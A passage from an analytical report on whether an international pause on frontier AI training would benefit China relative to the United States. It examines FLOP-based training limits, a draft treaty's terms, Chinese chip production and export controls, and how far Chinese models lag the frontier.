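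A treaty that sets the same capability ceiling for everyone can still freeze the gap between China and the United States. Suppose capability is measured in months of American progress, with the best American model at 30 and the best Chinese one at 24. A ceiling at 30 would let China catch up, and one at 28 would leave it two months behind. A ceiling at 20 would leave it six months behind, just as a standstill would, because both models are already above that limit.

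An agreement that openly froze each country at its current level would be hard for the trailing country to accept, because its limit would be lower. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set similarly unequal limits on battleships, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. Chinese officials who object to American companies setting the rules would probably object to a smaller allowance too. If an agreement did freeze China in second place, it would more likely use one low limit for both countries.

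Capability is also hard to limit directly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit it, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They propose limiting training compute instead, which a developer can estimate in advance.

### Three limits in FLOP

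A common rule of thumb for the compute in a training run is

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations (FLOP). A company renting just under 750 H100s, the threshold in the November rule, would need about four months to repeat the run at 40% of peak speed.

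Larger runs have followed. The largest known is Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute. For China, ChinaTalk cites a figure of roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP from Epoch's data and reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 by 20 October 2026.

| Limit on a single run | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | Largest Chinese runs (about 2 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26) |
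|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 times the limit | 20 times the limit | 500 times the limit |
| 10^25 FLOP | A third of the limit | Twice the limit | 50 times the limit |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3% of the limit | A fifth of the limit | 5 times the limit |

A limit of 10^26, which Beijing has also proposed as a threshold for export licences, would not yet affect China. American companies could not repeat a run the size of Grok 4, while Chinese companies could make their largest runs five times larger. The gap between the largest American and Chinese runs could shrink from 25-fold to fivefold, but American companies would still have the models they have already trained. This case, where the limit lies between the two countries' largest runs, comes closest to what American critics of a pause fear.

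A limit of 10^24 would ban training runs as large as some that Chinese developers have already done, including one from two years ago. Both countries would keep their existing models, but neither could train another above the limit. A limit of 10^25 would have much the same effect on the largest models, though it would still allow new models the size of DeepSeek-V3. Either limit would work more like the standstill that Chinese commentators fear.

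The American figures are the least certain. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from their models' benchmark scores. Grok 4 is more than a year old, and frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the newest American runs are several times larger than Grok 4's, and a limit of 10^26 would cut American runs by more than the table shows. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss more Chinese models than others.

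FLOP is an imperfect measure of capability too. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. If it used them all, the same training would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times as much. ChinaTalk points out that developers short of compute often choose this design, and that counting FLOP makes their models look weaker than they are. A limit in FLOP would therefore restrict Chinese developers less than their models' size suggests. But American developers can use the same design, so this doesn't give China a lasting advantage.

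A cap on the size of each training run also does not restrict the number of runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use most of their research and development compute for experiments and other work besides the final run. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP per run, an American company with sixteen times as many chips as a Chinese rival could not train a larger model, but it could test far more ideas for training a better one.

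### Whether research stops too

A training limit alone would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models even if the limit were below the compute developers commonly use today (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

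Even the slowest of these rates would soon make a fixed limit ineffective. After three years of threefold annual gains, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 27 × 10^24 FLOP today, more than the largest Chinese runs have used. After a little under six years, it would match a run the size of Grok 4. At sixtyfold a year, reaching these two levels would take about ten and eighteen months. These estimates assume that research continues at its usual speed, but it might slow if nobody could test new methods at full scale.

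If research stayed unrestricted, a low limit would resemble a standstill only at first. Chinese and American developers could both improve their methods and eventually pass the level where they had stopped. The United States could run more experiments because it has more chips, while China could read published papers and copy what worked. It isn't obvious which advantage would matter more.

Scher and colleagues' draft would close this route by restricting research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. An international technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as prohibited or controlled. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would stay unrestricted, which suits China's AI Plus program.

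Losing general research could still set back a country short of chips. Moonshot claims that two design changes make its Kimi K3 model scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese developers use such changes to try to make up for missing hardware. Under the draft, the technical body would probably restrict that work. American companies would lose the same freedom, but they have more chips to use if the agreement ends.

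A research ban would also preserve any advantage American companies already have from unpublished methods, though the draft weakens this effect, perhaps unintentionally. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and its developer would have to show the technical body its training code and data. A company using a secret method in such a run would therefore have to disclose it to an organisation that Beijing helps to oversee. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

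### The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval before starting runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Companies could keep running existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, this would let a company train DeepSeek-V3 on another 450 billion tokens, about 3% of its original training data. That is plenty to adapt the model for a factory or a hospital, but probably not enough to make it a much better general model. The technical body could also allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

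The draft would give China the same formal power as the United States. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This answers the complaint that China would be joining an agreement whose rules others had written. Neither government could raise the limit without the other's consent, so China could stop the United States from returning to larger training runs while the agreement held.

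Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their plan. But most of the plan's terms would not advance China's AI capabilities. Both countries have already exceeded the training limit, and the research rules would slow both. Scher and colleagues probably mean that the United States would lose the chance to extend its lead and profit from it. That would still be a relative gain for China if the gap would otherwise grow.

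### Whether chip production stops

The draft allows factories to keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track them. The executive council could cap annual output at a level that replaced old chips and allowed modest growth. As with a limit on training, the cap could hold each country near its current level, which would keep China far behind, or set the same maximum for both, which would let Chinese factories expand towards it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

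The agreement would make it easier for China to buy AI chips than the equipment to make them. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, whereas American rules have often applied a presumption of denial to Chinese buyers. That probably would not repeal the November rule by itself, because an international body's approval does not oblige the United States to grant its own. Transfers of chip-making equipment would need consensus in the executive council, so the United States could block them. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that chips are useful for a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after that country had left the agreement.

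The draft's restrictions on hardware research could hurt China more. They cover "advancements in the fabrication" of AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones. It is unclear from this wording whether a Chinese factory would be making an advancement if it learned to do what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, already does. If so, China would be stuck with its current manufacturing technology while American companies kept buying from TSMC's better factories. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for an exception for techniques already in use elsewhere.

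The register of existing chips would also be a problem for Chinese companies. Within 120 days, every member would have to declare each group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. An accurate register would reveal much of this smuggling, so Chinese companies would probably want an amnesty before they filled it in.

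### When the limits start and end

Scher and colleagues envision reaching their full agreement in stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and research on verification. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Next, they would negotiate binding limits, which would begin only in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe, and then its development.

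For China, the delay before the fourth stage may matter as much as the limits. During the early stages, American companies could keep training and Washington would not have to relax its chip controls. If the gap grew during that time, a low common limit would preserve the wider gap, similar to what the Global Times accused Amodei of planning. China would lose less if the early stages were short or if the parties agreed to a temporary limit while they negotiated.

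The end of an agreement can also favour one side. Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the training limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. After that, the limit would rise in steps as the conditions were met.

Each increase in the compute limit would be worth more to the country with more chips. At 40% of peak speed, a ninety-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s, one of 10^26 takes about 32,000, and one of 10^27 takes about 320,000. A large Chinese company could probably reach the lower limits, but perhaps only American companies could reach 10^27, even though the same limit would apply to both countries.

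Finke also warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. A fixed end date would then benefit whoever had stockpiled the most hardware. Under his proposal, members could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He bases that period partly on how fast companies have built a frontier data centre. A country with idle chips could resume training almost as soon as the notice ran out, while a country without them would still be building capacity.

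Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that is much harder to leave. It has no end date, and a departing country must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. This would prevent China from building up its chip factories under the agreement and then leaving with them. But Beijing has spent years trying to avoid depending on foreign chips, and it seems unlikely to accept a rule that could make it lose its own chip industry. Washington would probably dislike the rule just as much.

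### How long a compute limit would work

Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues that governments could lose the ability to enforce limits like these, because inspectors have to watch smaller groups of chips as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell to a third each year, the draft's threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 within three years. Barnett therefore thinks a pause of more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Smuggling and training across many small sites would make enforcement even harder.

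He sees no clear point of no return, so he wants governments to prepare early. His recommendations include keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and allowing chip-making equipment only into countries likely to accept future inspections. This gives people who want an enforceable pause a reason to oppose Chinese self-sufficiency in chips, even if they don't want to keep China behind. China could weaken that reason by agreeing to inspections of its chip factories, but it would have to agree before knowing what limits it was accepting.

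Delay would also widen what a pause had to cover. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run a copy of it. Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling training is no longer enough, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters.

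A training limit agreed now would leave the data centres behind AI Plus free to serve hospitals and factories. An agreement reached after someone had built a dangerous model would be much worse for a government that puts deployment first, because it might require inspectors to check what those data centres were running and to switch them off if the inspectors could not find out.

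## Whether China's chip industry would catch up while training is halted

The best reason to think China would gain from a training-only pause is that its chip factories would keep running. Since they would also keep running without a pause, the gain would come from preventing American companies, which have far more chips, from training better models in the meantime. If China's share of the world's AI chips would rise over the next few years, a pause would let it avoid competing in the years when it is weakest. But if its share would fall, a pause would only postpone the race to a worse moment for China.

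### From design to software

**Design.** Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba design their own. Chinese engineers have to limit their designs to what Chinese factories can make. According to Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, the current Ascend 950 has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous model. The study suggests that Huawei probably shrank the dies because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The chip performs about 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's 2022 H100. Some Chinese companies have their chips made abroad instead, but since the November rule the foundries TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a report relayed by ChinaTalk.

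**Lithography.** Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light, and American-led export controls keep China from getting the Dutch machines that produce it. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

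**Logic fabrication.** SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030. SMIC also has to worry about yield, the share of dies that work. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres work. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies of area A is then

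0.7^(A/137).

That gives a yield of 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18% for one of 665, so Huawei's smaller dies would roughly double the working silicon on each wafer. SMIC can probably make enough of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that SMIC's advanced lines could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, put the Chinese memory maker CXMT at about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best. Chinese companies have relied on more than ten million foreign memory stacks that they stockpiled before the December 2024 controls took effect. They will probably use up the stockpile this year.

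**Packaging** joins processor and memory dies into one unit. Chinese firms did this work for foreign chipmakers for decades and are relatively good at it. Huawei wants to use that skill to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, which is far finer than anything SMIC can print. China can still import most of the machines needed for a two-layer stack. Epoch AI notes that Besi, the Dutch maker of one such machine, made 45% of its sales in China by the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei is trying the technique on phone chips first and doesn't plan a stacked version of its Ascend AI chip until 2030. Large AI chips are harder to stack because they give off much more heat than phone chips and their bigger dies are more likely to contain a defect. A stack fails if either die is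 bad. At the same assumed defect density, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies.

Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips by 2025. DeepSeek is now moving its code to CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

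A halt could help with software in particular. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) argues that scarce compute forces Chinese companies to choose between better models soon and independence from foreign suppliers later. If nobody could train a frontier model, DeepSeek would give up much less by having its engineers spend a year on CANN. But a halt would also stop large training runs, which are a good way to find faults in such software.

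### How much Huawei produces

Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 910-series chips in 2025, according to an earlier Epoch AI article. Epoch AI now estimates total Ascend production at 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations had treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption for 2025, double the highest public estimate. Outside analysts have therefore tended to underestimate Huawei's chip production.

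But chip counts overstate Huawei's strength. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's total (at most 6%, allowing for uncertainty). The Council on Foreign Relations also gets 4% for 2026, assuming two million Huawei chips. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate of 1–2% from the Institute for Progress.

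Estimates of the individual chips differ too. Tom's Hardware places one version of the Ascend 950 between the H100 and its stronger successor, the H200, while Epoch AI estimates that the 950 has half the H100's speed. They probably differ because the 950 can also work with four-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. The 950 is twice as fast with four-bit numbers as with eight-bit ones, and its four-bit rate is almost the same as the H100's eight-bit rate.

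Most of Huawei's production this year depends on something other than Chinese HBM. In Epoch AI's estimate, the 1.5 million chips consist of:

- 750,000 with slower, non-HBM memory that could come from CXMT;
- 430,000 with stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign memory;
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM.

Huawei's mix of foreign and domestic parts explains why forecasts of its progress seem to contradict each other. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei to slip to 2% of Nvidia's output in 2027. Epoch AI counts only chips with Chinese HBM and expects Nvidia's advantage to shrink from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. Huawei can get much better at making chips without foreign parts and still fall further behind Nvidia overall as its foreign parts run out.

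Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Epoch AI projects that the total bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. A chip has to fetch a model's parameters repeatedly to write an answer, so bandwidth often limits how many users it can serve. A training-only pause would leave companies running models, the kind of work for which Chinese chips are furthest from useless relative to Nvidia's.

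### Rented and smuggled chips

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the Institute expected China's compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with the rented part rising from one million to 2.8 million. American-designed chips would supply about 65% of the total.

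The 7% smuggling figure is hard to reconcile with the Institute's October estimate that smuggled chips already supplied 22% of China's compute. The October estimate implies about a million smuggled H100s out of 4.6 million, but 7% of 8.8 million is only about 620,000. China would have to lose a large part of its smuggled stock in a year, so the two percentages probably measure different things, such as all smuggled chips in one case and recent arrivals in the other. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a range that includes both figures.

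If the rule removed all rented compute and nothing replaced it, China would have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. Its compute would still grow from today's level, but much more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of what developers could use for frontier training, which needs large clusters. In ChinaTalk's model, China's frontier compute is delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops.

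The rule is unlikely to stop all of this renting. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If so, ByteDance could ask to keep some chips for video recommendations. Chinese companies may also still rent chips inside the United States. But the controls can prevent growth as well as remove existing compute. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, roughly equal to all the compute China rents, and American officials returned the applications without acting on them.

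Lost rentals would make the Chinese factories more important during a pause, since China would have fewer other ways to get chips. But the factories couldn't replace the rentals quickly. A loss of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026, and analysts cited by Lin expect Huawei to fill only part of the gap by 2027.

### A three-year halt in numbers

During a three-year halt, the ratio of US to Chinese compute could shrink even as the absolute gap grew. Suppose China starts with 10 units of compute and the United States with 72, roughly their percentage shares of the AI compute supplied worldwide since 2022, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The United States would then start with 7.2 times as much compute as China and a lead of 62 units.

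| Annual growth (China, United States) | China after three years | United States after three years | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50% | 58 | 243 | 4.2 | 185 |
| 50%, 50% | 34 | 243 | 7.2 | 209 |
| 42%, 80% | 29 | 420 | 14.7 | 391 |
| 50%, 10% | 34 | 96 | 2.8 | 62 |

In the first row, China's compute grows faster and the ratio falls from 7.2 to 4.2, but the absolute gap triples because the United States starts with so much more. If American compute grew by 50% a year, China's would have to grow by about 163% a year to keep the gap from widening.

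The ratio probably matters more for the quality of the next models. Under the earlier rule of thumb, doubling the American advantage adds a little over three months to the US lead. China would therefore resume training about two and a half months closer to the United States in the first row, and more than three months further behind in the third. The absolute gap matters more for how many users a country can serve or how many AI agents it can run at once.

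The 42% rate comes from a forecast, but most of the others are made up. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur expect Chinese AI compute to grow from 2,576.5 exaflops (10^18 operations a second) in 2026 to 10,524.3 in 2030, which implies growth of 42% a year. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports much faster recent growth, of 146% in the year to September 2026.

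Even so, China has lately been losing ground. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new AI compute at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If those trends continued through a halt, China would end up in roughly the third row. It would end up in the fourth row only if American companies bought far fewer chips because they couldn't train with them. The size of that cut would therefore matter as much to China as anything its own factories do.

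Whether China catches up also depends on how long the halt lasts. Chinese memory production should be much larger by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But stacked Ascend chips would only just be arriving, and Chinese advanced lithography machines probably wouldn't exist yet. A halt from 2027 to 2030 would therefore end before China had most of what it needs to catch up. Its factories might catch up if they had ten years.

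### Whether Chinese factories would lose orders

During a halt, developers would stop ordering chips for large training runs. Alibaba could also serve customers with the Nvidia chips it now uses for training, so for a while it could handle more customers without buying chips from Huawei.

Growing use of AI would make up for the lost training orders, though how soon depends on the share of compute that goes to training. Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a Chinese industry research centre, expects inference to take 85% of China's AI compute, according to 24 часа. If training took the other 15% and demand for inference grew by 42% a year, that growth would replace the lost orders in under six months. If training took half, it would take about two years. Either way, the lost orders would do little harm while memory supply limits production, because Huawei would still have enough customers waiting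 to keep its factories busy.

The state also guarantees some demand. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026) describes a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. Morgan Stanley estimates this would raise China's self-sufficiency in AI chips from 42% in 2025 to 70% by the end of the decade. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* suggests China may build chip capacity before it makes commercial sense.

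A pause that relaxed the export controls would threaten Huawei's sales more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) calculates that the recent change in US policy on chip sales cut the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Few of the newly permitted chips reached China in the first months, but large shipments would give Chinese developers more compute and take customers from Huawei. Beijing could still tell companies to buy Chinese chips, as it does now, but then it would benefit less from the relaxed controls.

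### Whether controls speed up substitution

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the United States should sell chips to China so that America doesn't lose control of the technology AI runs on. On this view, export controls force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, giving it the money and demanding customers it needs to improve. Keeping the controls during a pause would give Huawei several more years of this protection.

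Chinese companies are shifting toward local AI chips. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by The Business Times, Chinese technology executives planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). It has also brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027, ServerNews reports. SMIC's shares rose as much as 9% when Washington announced the November rule, because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips.

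These figures show that Chinese chips are replacing American ones, but not that China has more compute as a result. If Nvidia left the Chinese market, Huawei's market share would rise even if it didn't make any more chips. Huawei still makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, although Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold next year.

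The controls give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips but deny them the best lithography machines and memory. Huawei can use revenue from customers to improve its CANN software fairly quickly, but it can't buy an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's timetable for doing without American technology "has accelerated but hasn't changed". That seems about right, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and the controls have probably made it try harder while slowing its progress.

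Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* also objects that if Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's, Nvidia isn't missing much of a market, and if Nvidia's are better, selling them would speed up Chinese AI. Huang could reply that chips sold now could help DeepSeek this year and still hurt Huawei over the next ten years. That reply is stronger during a training halt, when China couldn't immediately use imported chips to train a better model. But China would still have those chips when training resumed.

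### Terms that would remove the gain

Tracking new chips would not by itself stop China from catching up in hardware. Even if every new Ascend chip had a serial number and inspectors knew where it was, Chinese companies could still own millions more of them when training resumed. Tracking would only make it harder for them to use the chips secretly during the pause.

A production cap, which the draft treaty allows for, could remove the gain. Under a cap that let each country's stock grow by 10% a year, the ratio in the example would stay at 7.2 however fast China could build factories. If each country could instead add 10 units a year, China would have 40 after three years and the United States 102, so the ratio would fall to about 2.6. American negotiators would presumably prefer the first cap and Chinese negotiators the second, provided that China could make that many chips, which it might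 not be able to do in the early years.

A newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists possible controls that go further, including watching for new chip factories, restricting their equipment and materials, inspecting what they make and being able to shut them down. Limits on equipment would hurt China most, as would the draft treaty's limits on hardware research.

Inspectors who counted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of processors would miss about half of the Ascend chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026, because those chips use other memory. Inspectors might consider this method because few companies make HBM and most advanced AI chips need it.

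The same list includes hardware that can run models but not train them. If all new chips were of this kind, China could serve its hospitals and factories without stockpiling chips for the next training race. Huawei already makes a chip a little like this out of necessity. It designed the 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 without HBM, for reading users' prompts, and the chip's slow memory makes it less useful for other work. A company could still try to train on it, however. If Huawei made mostly such chips during a halt, China's stockpile would be less useful for resuming training than one would expect from the number of chips.

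## How quickly Chinese developers would reach a frozen frontier

If a pause capped both countries' models at the American level, China could gain during the pause, because its developers could keep training until they matched the best American model. A one-year pause would erase the American lead in models if catching up took six months, but would leave much of it in place if catching up took three years. The time needed depends on how far behind Chinese developers start and how much of their progress comes from following American companies, which would have stopped advancing.

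### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the lag compare closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and most of the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the lag between the two kinds is a reasonable estimate of the lag between the countries. This comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

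Epoch AI publishes most of the figures below. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal web page by yaroslavvb, uses a general index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

| Models and test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, general index (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
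| Best open-weight models, same index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| GLM-5.2, a different general index (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking tasks (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

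The four-month figure favors the open-weight models. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not clearly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, it resampled them many times and treated the open-weight model as level with the frontier if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag becomes six months. Even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them to the public ones. American companies also don't release all their best models.

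The lag in months also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores just above GPT-5, which was eight months older, and just below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, so its lag could reasonably be put at either eight or five months.

AISI's range rests mostly on GLM-5.2, which matched American models four months older on short hacking tasks and one nearly seven months older on a simulated attack through a company's network. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network attack, falling short of a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was new, so its lag on long attacks is probably longer than the headline range. The simulated networks had nobody defending them. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two American models made in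 April.

When the frontier is moving fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. On the index yaroslavvb uses, GLM-5.2 matches a closed model only 3.4 months older, but it scores 51 while the best closed model at the time scores 60.

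Chinese models have at least become useful for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, and that DeepSeek's R1 could not in early 2025. Together, these measures make six or seven months a sensible starting point, though there are more reasons to think it too short than too long.

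### How followers catch up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies that spend so much less on compute stay as close to the frontier as they do.

One way to catch up is to copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Knowing that a method works helps because a developer can then put all its effort into it. But the developer still has to discover which details matter and then train a model, and the training run alone might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily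 on experiments, which suggests that copying does not spare them most of the research.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them. At present this probably helps American companies more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A common ceiling might reduce this advantage slightly, since only companies still below it could offer researchers the chance to train a better model than the company's last one.

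Distillation seems to help followers most. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a slightly smaller Qwen model, the copy scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%. The gap was wider on hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%, the copy 62.1%, and the smallest copy only 33.8%. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. But distilled models often do best on the tests their makers had in mind, and a developer that wants strong reasoning usually still has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

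A follower can pass the leader only through its own research. Chinese developers have found several ways to save compute, but Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to innovate at least as fast, because testing ideas takes compute and some ideas work better at a larger scale. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them cheaply and adapting them with little compute, though the timing does not prove that the controls caused this. These skills would help AI Plus more than they would help developers reach a frozen frontier, because most of them make existing models cheaper to use.

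### Catch-up as an equation

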